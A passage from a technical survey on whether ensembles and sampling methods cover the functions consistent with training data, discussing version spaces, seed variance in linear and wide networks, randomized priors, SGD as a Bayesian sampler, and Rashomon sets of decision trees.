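If each member is drawn uniformly from all the rules, any particular rule is extremely unlikely, but half of the rules label any given mixed pattern "cow", so $q = 1/2$. Five members then all agree on a given pattern only one time in 16, so on average they disagree on 94% of the mixed patterns, however many features there are. But if only 1% of training runs produce a network that labels some pattern "cow", five members agree on that pattern 95% of the time.

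### When a close match is enough

Function coverage only requires each consistent function to lie close to some member, so fewer members are needed. With five features, suppose a member counts as close to a rule if they differ on at most three of the 30 mixed patterns. Each member is then close to 4,526 rules, including its own. Covering all 2^30 rules still takes at least 2^30/4,526, or about 237,000, members.

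The same calculation works for any set of $n$ inputs if the hypothesis class can label them in every possible way. There are $2^n$ labellings with two labels, and $\binom{n}{i}$ of them differ from a given member on exactly $i$ inputs. To have a member within $r$ errors of every labelling, an ensemble needs

$$K \ge \frac{2^n}{\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{n}{i}}.$$

For 100 inputs and at most 10 errors, this comes to about $6.5 \times 10^{16}$ members. The true minimum may be higher, because the bound assumes that no labelling is close to two members at once. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, make the same point without the tolerance: a sufficiently expressive class allows $q^n$ labellings of $n$ off-distribution inputs with $q$ classes, so one might need exponentially many hypotheses to approximate the right one. (OOD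 stands for out-of-distribution.)

The required number of members falls quickly as the tolerance grows, but the guarantee is then of little use. An ensemble needs at least 25,000 members to guarantee that one of them labels 70 of the 100 inputs correctly, and at least 36 to guarantee 60 correct labels. Two members are enough to guarantee 50, because if they give opposite labels on every input, one of them must be right on at least half.

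Restricting the class of functions reduces the required ensemble size far more than relaxing the tolerance does. Take 100 beams with different loads, whose outcomes the training data leave open. Threshold rules can label them in only 101 ways, one for each place the threshold can fall in the ordering. Each member is within 10 errors of every threshold rule up to ten places away, so five well-placed members cover all 101 labellings. The bound of $6.5 \times 10^{16}$ members applies to a class that allows every possible labelling.

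### Two members can disagree everywhere

Two functions can cover the whole disagreement region even when there are far too many consistent functions for an ensemble to include them all. Suppose one rule outputs "cow" only if all $m$ features are 1, and another outputs "cow" if any feature is 1. Both fit the training data, where the features are either all 1 or all 0. On every pattern that mixes 1s and 0s, the first rule outputs "camel" and the second outputs "cow", so together they cover the whole disagreement region for these features, whether $m$ is 2 or 200.

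This pair is a poor shortlist, like the two thresholds at the ends of the beam interval. With five features, neither rule matches the rule based on the animal. On a photograph of a cow in a desert with no fence, one of the two rules gives the right answer, but the ensemble doesn't indicate which.

The two rules are the extremes of the version space in a sense Tom Mitchell made precise. One function is more general than another if it outputs 1 wherever the other does and also somewhere else. The most general consistent functions form a boundary called $G$, and the most specific ones form a boundary called $S$. As Mitchell explains in the lecture slides for his textbook *Machine Learning*, every function in the version space lies between these boundaries. For the full set of feature rules, $S$ contains only the "all" rule and $G$ contains only the "any" rule.

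An ensemble containing both boundaries therefore has complete region coverage. If two consistent functions disagree on $x$, one outputs 1 there, and so does some function in $G$ that is at least as general. The other outputs 0, and so does some function in $S$ that is at least as specific.

But the boundaries aren't always small. None of the five one-feature rules is more general than another, so all five belong to both boundaries. An ensemble from this class needs all five to cover the disagreement region completely. Without the fence rule, for example, the ensemble agrees on photographs where the fence differs from every other feature. An ensemble of three rules misses six of the 30 mixed patterns. The class with a billion rules, by comparison, needs only two members for complete region coverage. In some classes the boundaries can grow exponentially with the number of training examples,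 as David Haussler pointed out in 1987.

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, tried to train two neural networks toward these extremes, so they could find inputs in the disagreement region and ask for their labels. To use only two networks, they ranked functions by how often each one outputs 1 on a random input, and looked for a network near each end of the ranking. Two networks chosen this way can miss part of the region. If all the mixed patterns are equally common, the five one-feature rules tie in the ranking, and any two of them disagree on only 16 of the 30 patterns.

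Both networks trained on the real examples. One also trained on random unlabelled inputs that the researchers arbitrarily marked as 0, and the other on random inputs marked as 1. These background examples would have overwhelmed the real ones if given equal influence, so the training procedure scaled each background update by the network's current error on a real example. As the network fit the training data better, the background updates shrank towards zero.

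In one test, the networks had to predict whether an electrical power system was operating securely. With 500 random examples plus 300 selected from the inputs on which the two networks disagreed, the error was 5.17%, against 5.47% for 800 random examples. With 2,000 selected examples instead of 300, it was 4.21% against 4.82%. These gains show that the disagreements were informative, but Cohn and colleagues did not measure how much of the disagreement region the two networks had found. They also warn that for networks with many hidden units, the region may cover the whole input space until the network has almost learned the concept, when the method can add little.

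### Why random seeds may stay away from the extremes

An ordinary deep ensemble has no equivalent of the background examples, so training does not reward its members for answering 1 as rarely or as often as possible on other inputs.

An ensemble of linear classifiers can miss both extreme rules even though each member can represent them. A classifier that adds up the five features and compares the total with a threshold gives the "all" rule at a threshold of 4.5 and the "any" rule at 0.5. But gradient descent with the usual logistic loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the training classes. The training examples have totals of 0 and 5, so with equally scaled features that boundary has equal weights and a threshold of 2.5. It outputs "cow" when at least three of the five features are 1. With enough training, every seed arrives at this majority rule, so the ensemble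 agrees on all 30 mixed patterns.

Training a network with hidden layers can lead to different solutions, so networks trained from different seeds may differ. But Cohn and colleagues saw a similar problem in a small network trained to output 1 inside either of two triangles. Their first random sample contained no points from the right-hand triangle. They treated inputs with outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain and requested more labels there. All the uncertain inputs lay in the left half, and after ten rounds of new labels the network still had not found the right-hand triangle. The data were consistent with a second positive area on the right, but the trained network confidently output 0 there. Cohn and colleagues measured one network's confidence rather than disagreement between seeds, but if networks trained from other seeds extrapolate in the same way, the ensemble will also agree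 on 0 in that area.

### Diverse members that are all wrong

Benoit and colleagues prove that even a large ensemble whose members are forced to differ can miss the right function. Their Proposition 2 concerns $n$ off-distribution inputs with two possible labels and a hypothesis class that can label them in any way. There can be $2n - 1$ hypotheses that all fit the training data, agree pairwise on at most half of the $n$ inputs, and each label no more than half of them correctly.

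For four inputs, the construction starts from eight labellings, with Y for one label and N for the other:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| B | Y | N | Y | N |
| C | Y | Y | N | N |
| D | Y | N | N | Y |
| Opposite of A | N | N | N | N |
| Opposite of B | N | Y | N | Y |
| Opposite of C | N | N | Y | Y |
| Opposite of D | N | Y | Y | N |

Any two rows agree on exactly two inputs, except that a row and its opposite agree on none. If row A is the true labelling, the other seven rows make up an ensemble that meets the diversity condition. Six of them get two inputs right and the opposite of A gets none right, so no member is more accurate than random guessing.

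The true labelling might not be in the table. If it is YYYN, swapping Y and N in the last column of every row turns row A into YYYN. The swap doesn't change whether any two rows agree on input 4, so all the pairwise agreements stay the same, and the other seven rows still score at most 50%. The same method works for any true labelling.

The table for eight inputs contains each of the rows A to D written twice in succession, each of them followed by its opposite, and the opposites of these eight results. Engineers call this list a Hadamard code and use it to send messages over noisy channels, where it helps that the codewords are far apart. Repeated doubling gives 2,047 bad hypotheses for 1,024 inputs. Benoit and colleagues state the proposition for any $n$, but the proof needs a Hadamard code of length $n$. Such codes exist for every power of two but not for every number. With three inputs,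 for instance, no five hypotheses meet all the conditions. Benoit and colleagues also prove a version for a prime number of classes $q$, in which every member can have an accuracy of at most $1/q$.

The ensemble of seven still has complete region coverage, since every column has both a Y and an N. The proposition therefore concerns whether an ensemble contains a good function, and gives no reason to distrust the ensemble's warnings.

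It is also a worst case, because the hypotheses in the table are deliberately chosen to avoid the true labelling, and there is no reason to expect a training procedure to do the same. But random labellings do little better. The best of 2,047 random labellings of 1,024 inputs typically gets about 55% right. At most $2n$ labellings of $n$ inputs can agree pairwise on half the inputs or less. If an ensemble has $2n$ members that meet this condition, one more than in the proposition, the true labelling cannot be added without breaking it, so at least one member must beat chance, though perhaps by only a single input.

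Diversity alone therefore guarantees almost nothing about the best member. Benoit and colleagues point out that training methods that force networks to disagree often succeed with just two hypotheses on datasets of far more than two inputs. They conclude that the hypotheses must also be biased towards functions that generalise, and they test this with different architectures. Mitchell had already argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that learning needs such a bias. A bias towards one-feature rules cuts a billion candidates to five, so a small ensemble is a reasonable way to look for the intended function, provided that training has a fair chance of finding it.

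## Which functions random initialisation reaches, in theory

For linear models with numerical outputs, we can calculate exactly how much of the randomness in an ensemble's starting weights remains after training, and therefore which functions consistent with the training data the ensemble can reach.

### What training leaves unchanged in a linear model

Suppose a model predicts $w \cdot x$ and has more weights than training examples, so that many values of $w$ fit the data. Training minimises $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, whose gradient is

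$$\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i.$$

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so every step of gradient descent moves $w$ within their span, the set of all such weighted sums. Now split the initial weights $w_0$ into a part inside the span and a part at right angles to it. Training moves the part inside the span to the only value that fits the examples. It never changes the other part, which has no effect on the training predictions. Each member therefore ends at

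$$w_\infty = w_{\text{fit}} + w_{0\perp},$$

where $w_{\text{fit}}$ is the same for every member and $w_{0\perp}$ is the untouched part of its initial weights. The order of the examples makes no difference. If $x_\perp$ is the component of a query $x$ outside the span, the member predicts $w_{\text{fit}} \cdot x + w_0 \cdot x_\perp$. When the initial weights are independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation $a$, the variance across members is

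$$a^2 \lVert x_\perp \rVert^2.$$

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) compares the ensemble's variance with the exact Bayesian answer. Suppose the prior on each true weight is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $t$. Noise-free labels determine the part of $w$ inside the span and leave the rest with its prior distribution. The posterior variance at $x$ is therefore $t^2 \lVert x_\perp \rVert^2$, and the ensemble's variance is $(a/t)^2$ times this.

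For example, a linear model with two weights might have one training example, the input $(1, 0)$ with label 1. Training sets the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at its initial value $w_2$. At the query $(1, 3)$, each ensemble member predicts $1 + 3w_2$, so the standard deviation across members is 0.3 if $a = 0.1$. The posterior standard deviation is 3 if $t = 1$. At the query $(5, 0)$, every linear function consistent with the training example predicts 5, so both standard deviations are zero.

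The ensemble's members thus disagree in the right directions, but the initial scale $a$ determines how much they disagree. Engineers usually choose $a$ to make training work well, not to reflect how large they expect the true weights to be. Young checked the formula on ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 weights and 20 examples, using initial scales from about 0.03 to 10. The measured variance differed from the formula's prediction by a median of 1.9%, and it matched the posterior variance only where $a$ equalled $t$.

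Initial weights of the wrong size do no harm if any numerical difference counts as disagreement, but their size matters when the model's output decides between two labels. Suppose the animal and the background are each coded as $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and they always agree in training. The fitted part of the weights is $(\frac{1}{2}, \frac{1}{2})$, which gives zero for a cow in a desert, $(1, -1)$. The initial weights therefore decide the label. Half the members output "cow", and the members of an ensemble of five disagree with probability 15/16, so region coverage is good. But if the initial weights have standard deviation $a = 0.1$, the weight on the animal has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.07, and a member that used only the animal would need a draw seven standard deviations from the mean. Function coverage is poor because almost every member uses both features about equally.

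The good region coverage depends on the tie. With a third feature, a fence that appears in every cow photograph and no camel photograph, the fitted weights give $-\frac{1}{3}$ for a cow in a desert with no fence. If $a = 0.1$, the spread across members is only 0.16, so about 2% of members answer "cow", and all five members of an ensemble answer "camel" 90% of the time. If $a = 1$, five members agree only 8% of the time.

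### Weight decay and random priors

Many training recipes include weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ that pulls every weight towards zero. In a linear model, the part of the weights outside the span of the training inputs doesn't affect the training error, so weight decay multiplies it by $e^{-\lambda s}$ over a training time $s$, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. By $\lambda s = 3$, the spread at $(1, 3)$ has fallen from 0.3 to 0.015. With enough training, every member reaches the same weights and makes the same predictions, although the data are consistent with any value of $w_2$. Starting every member at zero has the same effect. Networks with hidden layers can have several separate minima even with weight decay, so their members need not all converge to one function.

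A different penalty preserves the spread. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each member its own random weights $\tilde w$, drawn from the prior, and its own copy of the labels with random noise added. If the real labels contain normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the added noise has the same variance, and the member minimises

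$$\sum_i (\tilde y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{t^2}\lVert w - \tilde w \rVert^2.$$

This penalty pulls each member towards a different random point, whereas weight decay pulls them all towards zero. Osband and colleagues prove that for linear models each trained member is an exact sample from the posterior. In the example, the data carry no information about the second weight, so training leaves it at each member's own prior draw. If the label noise is small, the spread at $(1, 3)$ is close to 3, whatever the initial scale. The user still has to choose $t$, but now as an explicit assumption about the true weights.

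For neural networks, Osband and colleagues recommend a variant that adds a fixed, randomly initialised network to each member and trains the rest so that the sum fits the data. The members then agree on the training examples but differ elsewhere because their fixed networks differ. A trained member is no longer an exact posterior sample. The method addresses a problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards it receives for its actions. If the agent has never received a reward, an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero reward even in situations the agent has never tried. With the fixed networks added, some members predict rewards in unfamiliar situations, which gives the agent a reason to explore them.

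### When every member learns the same hedge

Young also proves that disagreement can vanish because training works too well. In his example, each input is 0 or 1, and a coin flip sets a hidden bit. Labels at input 0 are coin flips independent of the hidden bit, while the label at input 1 matches the hidden bit 90% of the time. The learner sees labels only at input 0 and must predict the label at input 1.

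People often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Here a few labels from input 1 would remove most of it, but no amount of data from input 0 would remove any. The correct prediction at input 1 gives each label a probability of 50%, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Knowing the hidden bit would still leave 0.325 nats of uncertainty from the 10% noise. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the epistemic uncertainty.

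An ensemble could represent uncertainty about the hidden bit if half its members gave label 1 a probability of 0.9 and half gave it 0.1. Their mutual information, the standard measure of disagreement, would be 0.368 nats. But each network minimises its expected loss by predicting 50%. Young's theorem assumes that the networks can represent the best predictor averaged over hidden bits and datasets, that this predictor is unique, and that training converges to it. Under these assumptions, all members learn the same 50% prediction, and their disagreement falls to zero regardless of the ensemble's size.

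Young tested this by training ensembles of eight small networks on a stream of tasks, each with a new hidden bit. The networks received twelve uninformative labels as input and had to predict a label from input 1. After 10 training steps, the mutual information averaged 0.231 nats, which reflected only the random initial weights. After 30,000 steps it was 0.00035 nats, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

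The averaged prediction in this example is still right, so the ensemble shows that the label is uncertain. But it also predicts 50% at input 0, where the labels are real coin flips, and because its members don't disagree, a user would treat the two cases alike.

The theorem applies most directly to networks that train on many related datasets and learn to predict from whichever one they are given as input. An ordinary deep ensemble trains on one fixed dataset. If all its examples are at input 0, the training loss does not depend on the prediction at input 1, so many functions that differ there minimise it equally well. Each member's prediction at input 1 then depends on its initial weights, as in the linear model. Young places practical ensembles between the two extremes, because engineers tune the initial scale and stop training after a finite time.

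### Very wide networks

A similar calculation works for some neural networks. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, consider networks whose hidden layers are so wide that individual weights barely move during training. The output is then almost a linear function of the change in the weights. The neural tangent kernel, $\Theta(x, x')$, measures how far a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$, and in the limit of infinite width it stays fixed throughout training. With squared-error loss and a single training example $(x_1, y_1)$, a network that starts as the function $f_0$ ends as

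$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{\Theta(x, x_1)}{\Theta(x_1, x_1)}\,\bigl(y_1 - f_0(x_1)\bigr).$$

Training corrects the error at $x_1$ and changes the output at $x$ in proportion. The ensemble members differ at $x$ because part of $f_0$ remains there after training. For a linear model, $\Theta(x, x') = x \cdot x'$, so the formula gives $1 + 3w_2$ in the earlier example. With more training examples, the fraction becomes a matrix expression.

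In the same limit the initial function is a Gaussian process, so its outputs at any set of inputs are jointly normal, with covariance $k(x, x')$. If $k$ and $\Theta$ were proportional, the trained networks would be samples from a Bayesian posterior. They are generally not proportional, because $\Theta$ contains a contribution from every layer and $k$ equals the last layer's contribution alone. Training adjusts the earlier layers too, but the initial functions lack the extra variance that a prior matching $\Theta$ would need.

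Suppose that a query $x$ and a single training input $x_1$ have $k(x,x) = k(x_1,x_1) = 1$ and $k(x,x_1) = 0.8$, while $\Theta(x,x) = \Theta(x_1,x_1) = 2$ and $\Theta(x,x_1) = 1.2$. Training then subtracts 0.6 times the initial output at $x_1$ from the initial output at $x$, which leaves a variance of $1 - 2(0.6)(0.8) + 0.36 = 0.40$. The posterior variance under a prior with covariance $\Theta$ is $2 - 1.2^2/2 = 1.28$, more than three times as large. Training only the last layer does give an exact posterior sample, but for a prior with covariance $k$, and its variance here is 0.36.

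To make up the missing variance, He and colleagues add to each member a random function that has covariance $\Theta - k$ and stays fixed during training. This resembles the random prior of Osband and colleagues, with the size and shape of the added function derived from the network's architecture. In the infinite-width limit, each trained member is then an exact sample from the posterior with prior covariance $\Theta$. He and colleagues prove that this posterior's variance is never smaller than the variance of a standard ensemble.

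He and colleagues compared corrected and standard ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits. The corrected ensembles made about 0.2% more errors on digits. On a mixture of digits and letters, where every answer for a letter counted as wrong, their error was over 15% lower than that of standard ensembles at a confidence threshold of 60%. When the networks were trained on photographs of objects and tested on both objects and house numbers, the corrected ensembles showed no clear advantage in this comparison.

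More disagreement does not always help, and He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell in general when it will, because no model matches reality exactly. The theory also leaves out feature learning. With a fixed kernel, the functions that different seeds produce share the same average and differ from it only by normally distributed noise. If that average relies on the background, no seed can come to favour the animal by learning different features. Networks of ordinary width do learn features, so their seeds might differ in ways that the theory excludes.

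Some ensembles also have no random initial function. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study models with a fixed layer of $D$ random features and a trained output layer that starts at zero. Each member has its own random features, and $D$ exceeds the number of training examples $N$. They prove that the average of infinitely many such members equals a single infinitely wide model. The variance across members is therefore the expected squared difference between one member and that wide model. It measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger, which may have little to do with how much the functions consistent with the training data differ.

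If the features are normally distributed, the variance is

$$\frac{\lVert h_\infty \rVert^2}{D - N - 1}\, r^2(x),$$

where $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of the matching Gaussian process and $\lVert h_\infty \rVert$ measures the size of the wide model's function. The ensemble again finds the right inputs and gets the scale wrong. With six examples, going from 200 features to 2,000 cuts the variance by a factor of about ten, although the data are the same and the larger model can represent more functions.

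For other features, even the pattern of variance across inputs can be wrong. Dern and colleagues trained models with 200 ReLU features on six points and found that the ensemble variance and the posterior variance differed substantially across the input range. Using the ensemble variance to decide where to collect more data could therefore lead to the wrong inputs, and rescaling the variance would not fix this. These models are simpler than real networks, but in experiments with trained three-layer networks, Dern and colleagues also found that an ensemble performs about as well as one larger network with the same total number of weights.

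### Different weights, same function

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows why the distance between members' weights can be a misleading measure of an ensemble's coverage. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so a network with five distinct hidden neurons has 120 arrangements that compute the same function.

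A network with spare neurons has even more ways to represent the same function. One can split a ReLU neuron with input weights $u$ and output weight $v$ into two neurons with weights $(\sqrt{c}\,u, \sqrt{c}\,v)$ and $(\sqrt{1-c}\,u, \sqrt{1-c}\,v)$, for any $c$ between 0 and 1. The first contributes a share $c$ of the original output and the second contributes the rest, so every value of $c$ gives different weights for the same function. The sum of squared weights also stays the same, so weight decay does not favour one split over another.

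Rügamer generated data from a network with five hidden neurons and trained networks on between 64 and 16,384 examples. For networks of the same size as the original, the variance of the predictions vanished as the data grew, while the variance of the weights stayed constant. In this setting, a deep ensemble approaches the same distribution over weights as the exact posterior, because both spread over the rearrangements of one network. These rearrangements all compute the same function, so the match does not show how well an ensemble covers different functions. The experiment also draws its training and test inputs from the same distribution, so it does not test inputs where the training data do not determine the function. Because weights can differ when predictions do not, a reference sample, including one from a long Monte Carlo run, should be compared with an ensemble by its predictions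 and not by its weights.

### Gradient descent as a sampler of functions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often two procedures produce each function that fits the training data. The first is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which updates the weights on small random batches of examples. The second draws all the weights at random from the initialisation distribution and discards every network that makes a training error. The functions that remain follow the Bayesian posterior for the prior that random weights define. Drawing weights until a large network fits by chance would take far too long, so they approximated this posterior with a Gaussian process.

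Their main experiment used networks with two hidden layers to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, with a training set of 10,000 images. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, functions. They drew a million samples with SGD and a million with Bayesian sampling. The two sets had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other architectures, datasets and variants of SGD, and concluded that the main bias towards some functions is already present before training.

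If so, a deep ensemble is roughly a small sample from a Bayesian posterior. This posterior strongly favours simple functions, so even a perfect sampler would almost never return most of the $10^{30}$ functions. Most of these label the test images almost at random, so missing them does little harm. But if the intended rule is more complex than a spurious one that fits the training data equally well, a perfect sampler may miss it too.

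The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the comparison counts two networks that agree on them as identical, even if they would disagree about everything off-distribution. Mingard and colleagues also found that the chance of an error varied greatly from image to image, and that errors on different images were roughly independent. This independence suggests that the runs differed on a few borderline digits, because runs that followed different rules would tend to differ on whole groups of images.

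The same experiments are a reason for caution about the wide-network theory. When Mingard and colleagues drew ten million samples from the neural tangent kernel limit, SGD had found every function in the sample, but about a third of the SGD runs produced functions that were not in it. They suggest that the limit's infinitesimal learning rate may be responsible. Optimiser, batch size and learning rate also measurably changed the functions' probabilities.

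Later work tested the related volume hypothesis, which holds that trained networks generalise well because, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume. The original evidence came from randomly sampling weights until a network fit the data, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that those tests used very simple tasks. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) reports that widening networks made those trained by SGD more accurate but had little effect on randomly sampled networks that fit the same data. SGD therefore has its own bias, towards functions with wider margins between the classes. Greater depth harmed both kinds of network similarly, which suggests that the architecture is the cause.

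The size of the training set may explain part of the conflict. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compares SGD with random sampling for three architectures and two datasets, and finds that SGD's advantage in accuracy generally shrinks as the training set grows. A clear gap in accuracy implies that the two methods tend to find different functions, so random sampling is a poorer guide to an ensemble's members when data are scarce, which is also when the most functions are consistent with the data. The two methods may still find different functions when their accuracy is equal.

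## Exact enumeration of near-optimal models in simple classes

Comparing gradient descent with random sampling shows whether the two methods find the same functions, but not which functions both miss. For some small classes of model, an algorithm can list every function that fits the data, or every function that comes close to the best fit. Researchers can then draw a sample from such a class and measure exactly how much the sample leaves out.

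The engineer with the beams can do this by hand. Suppose she records four yes-or-no facts about each of four beams.

| Beam | Old | Rusty | Painted | Long | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | broke |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | broke |
| 3 | no | no | yes | yes | held |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no | held |

A depth-one decision tree splits on one fact and predicts an outcome for each of its two values. With four facts and four ways to assign the outcomes, the class contains 16 trees. Three fit the table. One predicts that old beams break, one that rusty beams break, and one that unpainted beams break. Every tree that splits on length gets two beams wrong.

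The four facts can combine in 16 ways. The three trees agree on the four combinations in the table and disagree on the other 12, so the disagreement region contains every kind of beam she hasn't tested. Any two of the trees disagree on eight combinations, so an ensemble of two different trees has a region coverage of two thirds. For example, the trees for age and rust both predict that an old, rusty, painted beam will break, but the tree for paint predicts that it will hold.

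If a training procedure picks each member at random from the three trees, both members are the same tree a third of the time, and the expected coverage falls to 44%. If it always breaks ties in favour of the first column, every member uses age and the coverage is zero.

### Listing every good decision tree

Deeper trees need an algorithm. With ten yes-or-no features and up to four questions in a row, there are more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ possible trees. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, avoid going through them all by proving that most cannot be near-optimal. They score a tree $t$ by

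$$\mathrm{Obj}(t) = \hat{L}(t) + \lambda H_t,$$

where $\hat{L}(t)$ is the share of training examples that the tree gets wrong and $H_t$ is its number of leaves, the end points where it makes a prediction. If $\lambda = 0.01$, each leaf costs as much as misclassifying 1% of the examples. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is at most $1 + \epsilon$ times the best score. If the best score is 0.20 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.22.

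The TreeFARMS algorithm first uses an existing solver to find the best tree, which sets the threshold. It then grows partial trees, in which some leaves are final and others may still split, and discards a partial tree once no completion could meet the threshold.

Suppose there are 100 examples and a partial tree has four leaves. If its final leaves already misclassify 19 examples, its score will be at least $0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23$ even if the other leaves are perfect, so the algorithm discards the tree and every tree that could grow from it. If the final leaves misclassify only 15 examples, this bound is 0.19, which is low enough to keep the tree. But the unfinished leaves may contain examples with identical features and different labels, which no split can separate. If these force at least four more errors, the bound rises to at least 0.23. When the bound is exactly 0.22, the tree may qualify,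 but another split would add a leaf and push the score over the threshold, so the algorithm stops extending it.

These bounds also apply to parts of trees. After a split, the examples on each side form a smaller problem of the same kind. The algorithm finds every left subtree that stays within the threshold when combined with the best possible right subtree, and it finds the right subtrees in the same way. Different sequences of questions often lead to the same group of examples, and the algorithm solves each group only once.

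To save memory, the algorithm stores subtrees for the same group together if they have the same score. Xin and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 0.40, in which the five possible left subtrees score 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and the three possible right subtrees score 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. There are 15 combinations but only six pairs of distinct scores to check. One pair, 0.30 and 0.20, adds up to more than the threshold. The algorithm stores the remaining 14 trees in three entries, for total scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. Each entry can also include a count of its trees, which makes it possible to draw a tree uniformly at random from a set too large to write out.

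### How much of the set resampling recovers

Xin and colleagues compared the complete sets with what ordinary methods found in about the same time. One method was a random forest, which grows many trees on random resamples of the data and considers a random selection of features at each split. Another was CART, a standard method that chooses the best available split at each step, which they ran on many resamples. Multiplying the reported rates by the run times gives these approximate totals for some of their datasets:

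| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Found by random forest | Found by CART on resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car evaluation | 21,000 | 6 (0.03%) | 150 (0.7%) |
| FICO credit risk | 81,000 | 12,400 (15%) | 190 (0.2%) |
| COMPAS rearrest | 265,000 | 210 (0.08%) | 140 (0.05%) |
| Bar coupons | 5.1 million | 1,300 (0.03%) | 1,000 (0.02%) |
| Monk2 puzzle | 106 million | under 1 | 9 (0.00001%) |
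| Expensive restaurant coupons | 440 million | 7,800 (0.002%) | 1,400 (0.0003%) |

Xin and colleagues conclude that such methods find at best a tiny fraction of the set. On the credit-risk data, however, a random forest that ran for just over an hour found about 15%. Some of the low shares are unavoidable, because a few hundred trees can't be a large part of a hundred million. But many of the sampled trees were duplicates or were not near-optimal. In one run on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will be arrested again within two years, only 196 of the random forest's 767 distinct trees were near-optimal.

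They also tried finding the best tree for each of many resamples. This produced only about six near-optimal trees on COMPAS, because most resamples led either to the same few trees or to trees outside the set. One of their theorems helps explain the second problem. If one removes a fraction $f$ of the examples, the best tree for the remaining data is certain to be in the original set when

$$\epsilon \ge \frac{2f}{\mathrm{Obj}(t^*)},$$

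where $t^*$ is the best tree for all the data. If $t^*$ scores 0.30, removing 1% of the examples requires a tolerance of about 7%, but removing a quarter requires 167%. A method that creates variety by leaving out large parts of the data therefore has no guarantee of staying near-optimal.

A Bayesian sampler did even worse, producing 488 distinct trees on Monk2 in 46 seconds, of which only one or two on average were near-optimal. This shows that a sample from one definition of a plausible model can miss nearly all the models that another definition allows. The sampler may still have sampled its own posterior well, because its prior need not favour the same trees as a penalty on leaves.

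These shares are a stricter measure than function coverage. Two trees that apply the same splits in a different order can compute the same function, and a missing tree may differ from a sampled one on only a few inputs. The shares also don't measure region coverage, since the predictions of 200 trees out of 265,000 could still differ on most of the inputs where predictions from the full set differ.

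The complete list can also show whether the data or the training method explains why all the members of an ensemble rely on the same feature. Xin and colleagues measured how much each tree's error grew when they swapped a feature's values between examples. In the data on bar coupons, the most important features for every good tree recorded how often a person already went to bars, so the data would justify an ensemble whose members all relied on them. On Monk2, the first feature used varies widely among the near-optimal trees, so an ensemble whose members all started with the same one would reflect the training method rather than the data. Uniform samples from the stored set usually recovered the full range of a feature's importance, but only when they contained about a quarter of the trees.

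The size of the set depends heavily on $\lambda$ and the tolerance. COMPAS has 265,000 near-optimal trees with $\lambda = 0.01$ and a tolerance of 10%, but about $10^{12}$ with $\lambda = 0.005$ and a tolerance of 15%.

### Additive models, rule lists and searching without a list

Researchers have extended this work to other simple classes. *VAR* (Iin, 2025) lists generalized additive models among the classes with complete enumerations. An additive model sums a separate score for each feature, and because the scores are usually real numbers, nobody can list every good model. But if the features are fixed and the loss is smooth, the loss is nearly quadratic around its minimum. The near-optimal scores then fill a roughly ellipsoidal region, and one can store a description of that region instead.

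Rule lists apply the first matching rule in a fixed order, and Iin describes the available methods for them as producing incomplete samples of the near-optimal models. Rule sets have no order, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) includes them among the classes whose near-optimal models researchers can enumerate completely.

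A faster approach is to search for a model with a particular property without listing the rest. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) use a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program keeps the model's error within the tolerance while minimising another quantity, such as the difference in error rates between two groups of people. This finds an extreme member of the Rashomon set but does not count the others. Estimating region coverage requires a search that maximises disagreement between models.

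### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, built such a search for linear classifiers. They start with the classifier $h_0$ that makes the fewest training errors, and consider the set $S_\epsilon$ of all linear classifiers whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher. *Ambiguity* is the share of training examples on which at least one classifier in the set contradicts $h_0$:

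$$\alpha_\epsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)].$$

*Discrepancy* is the largest share of examples on which any single classifier in the set contradicts $h_0$:

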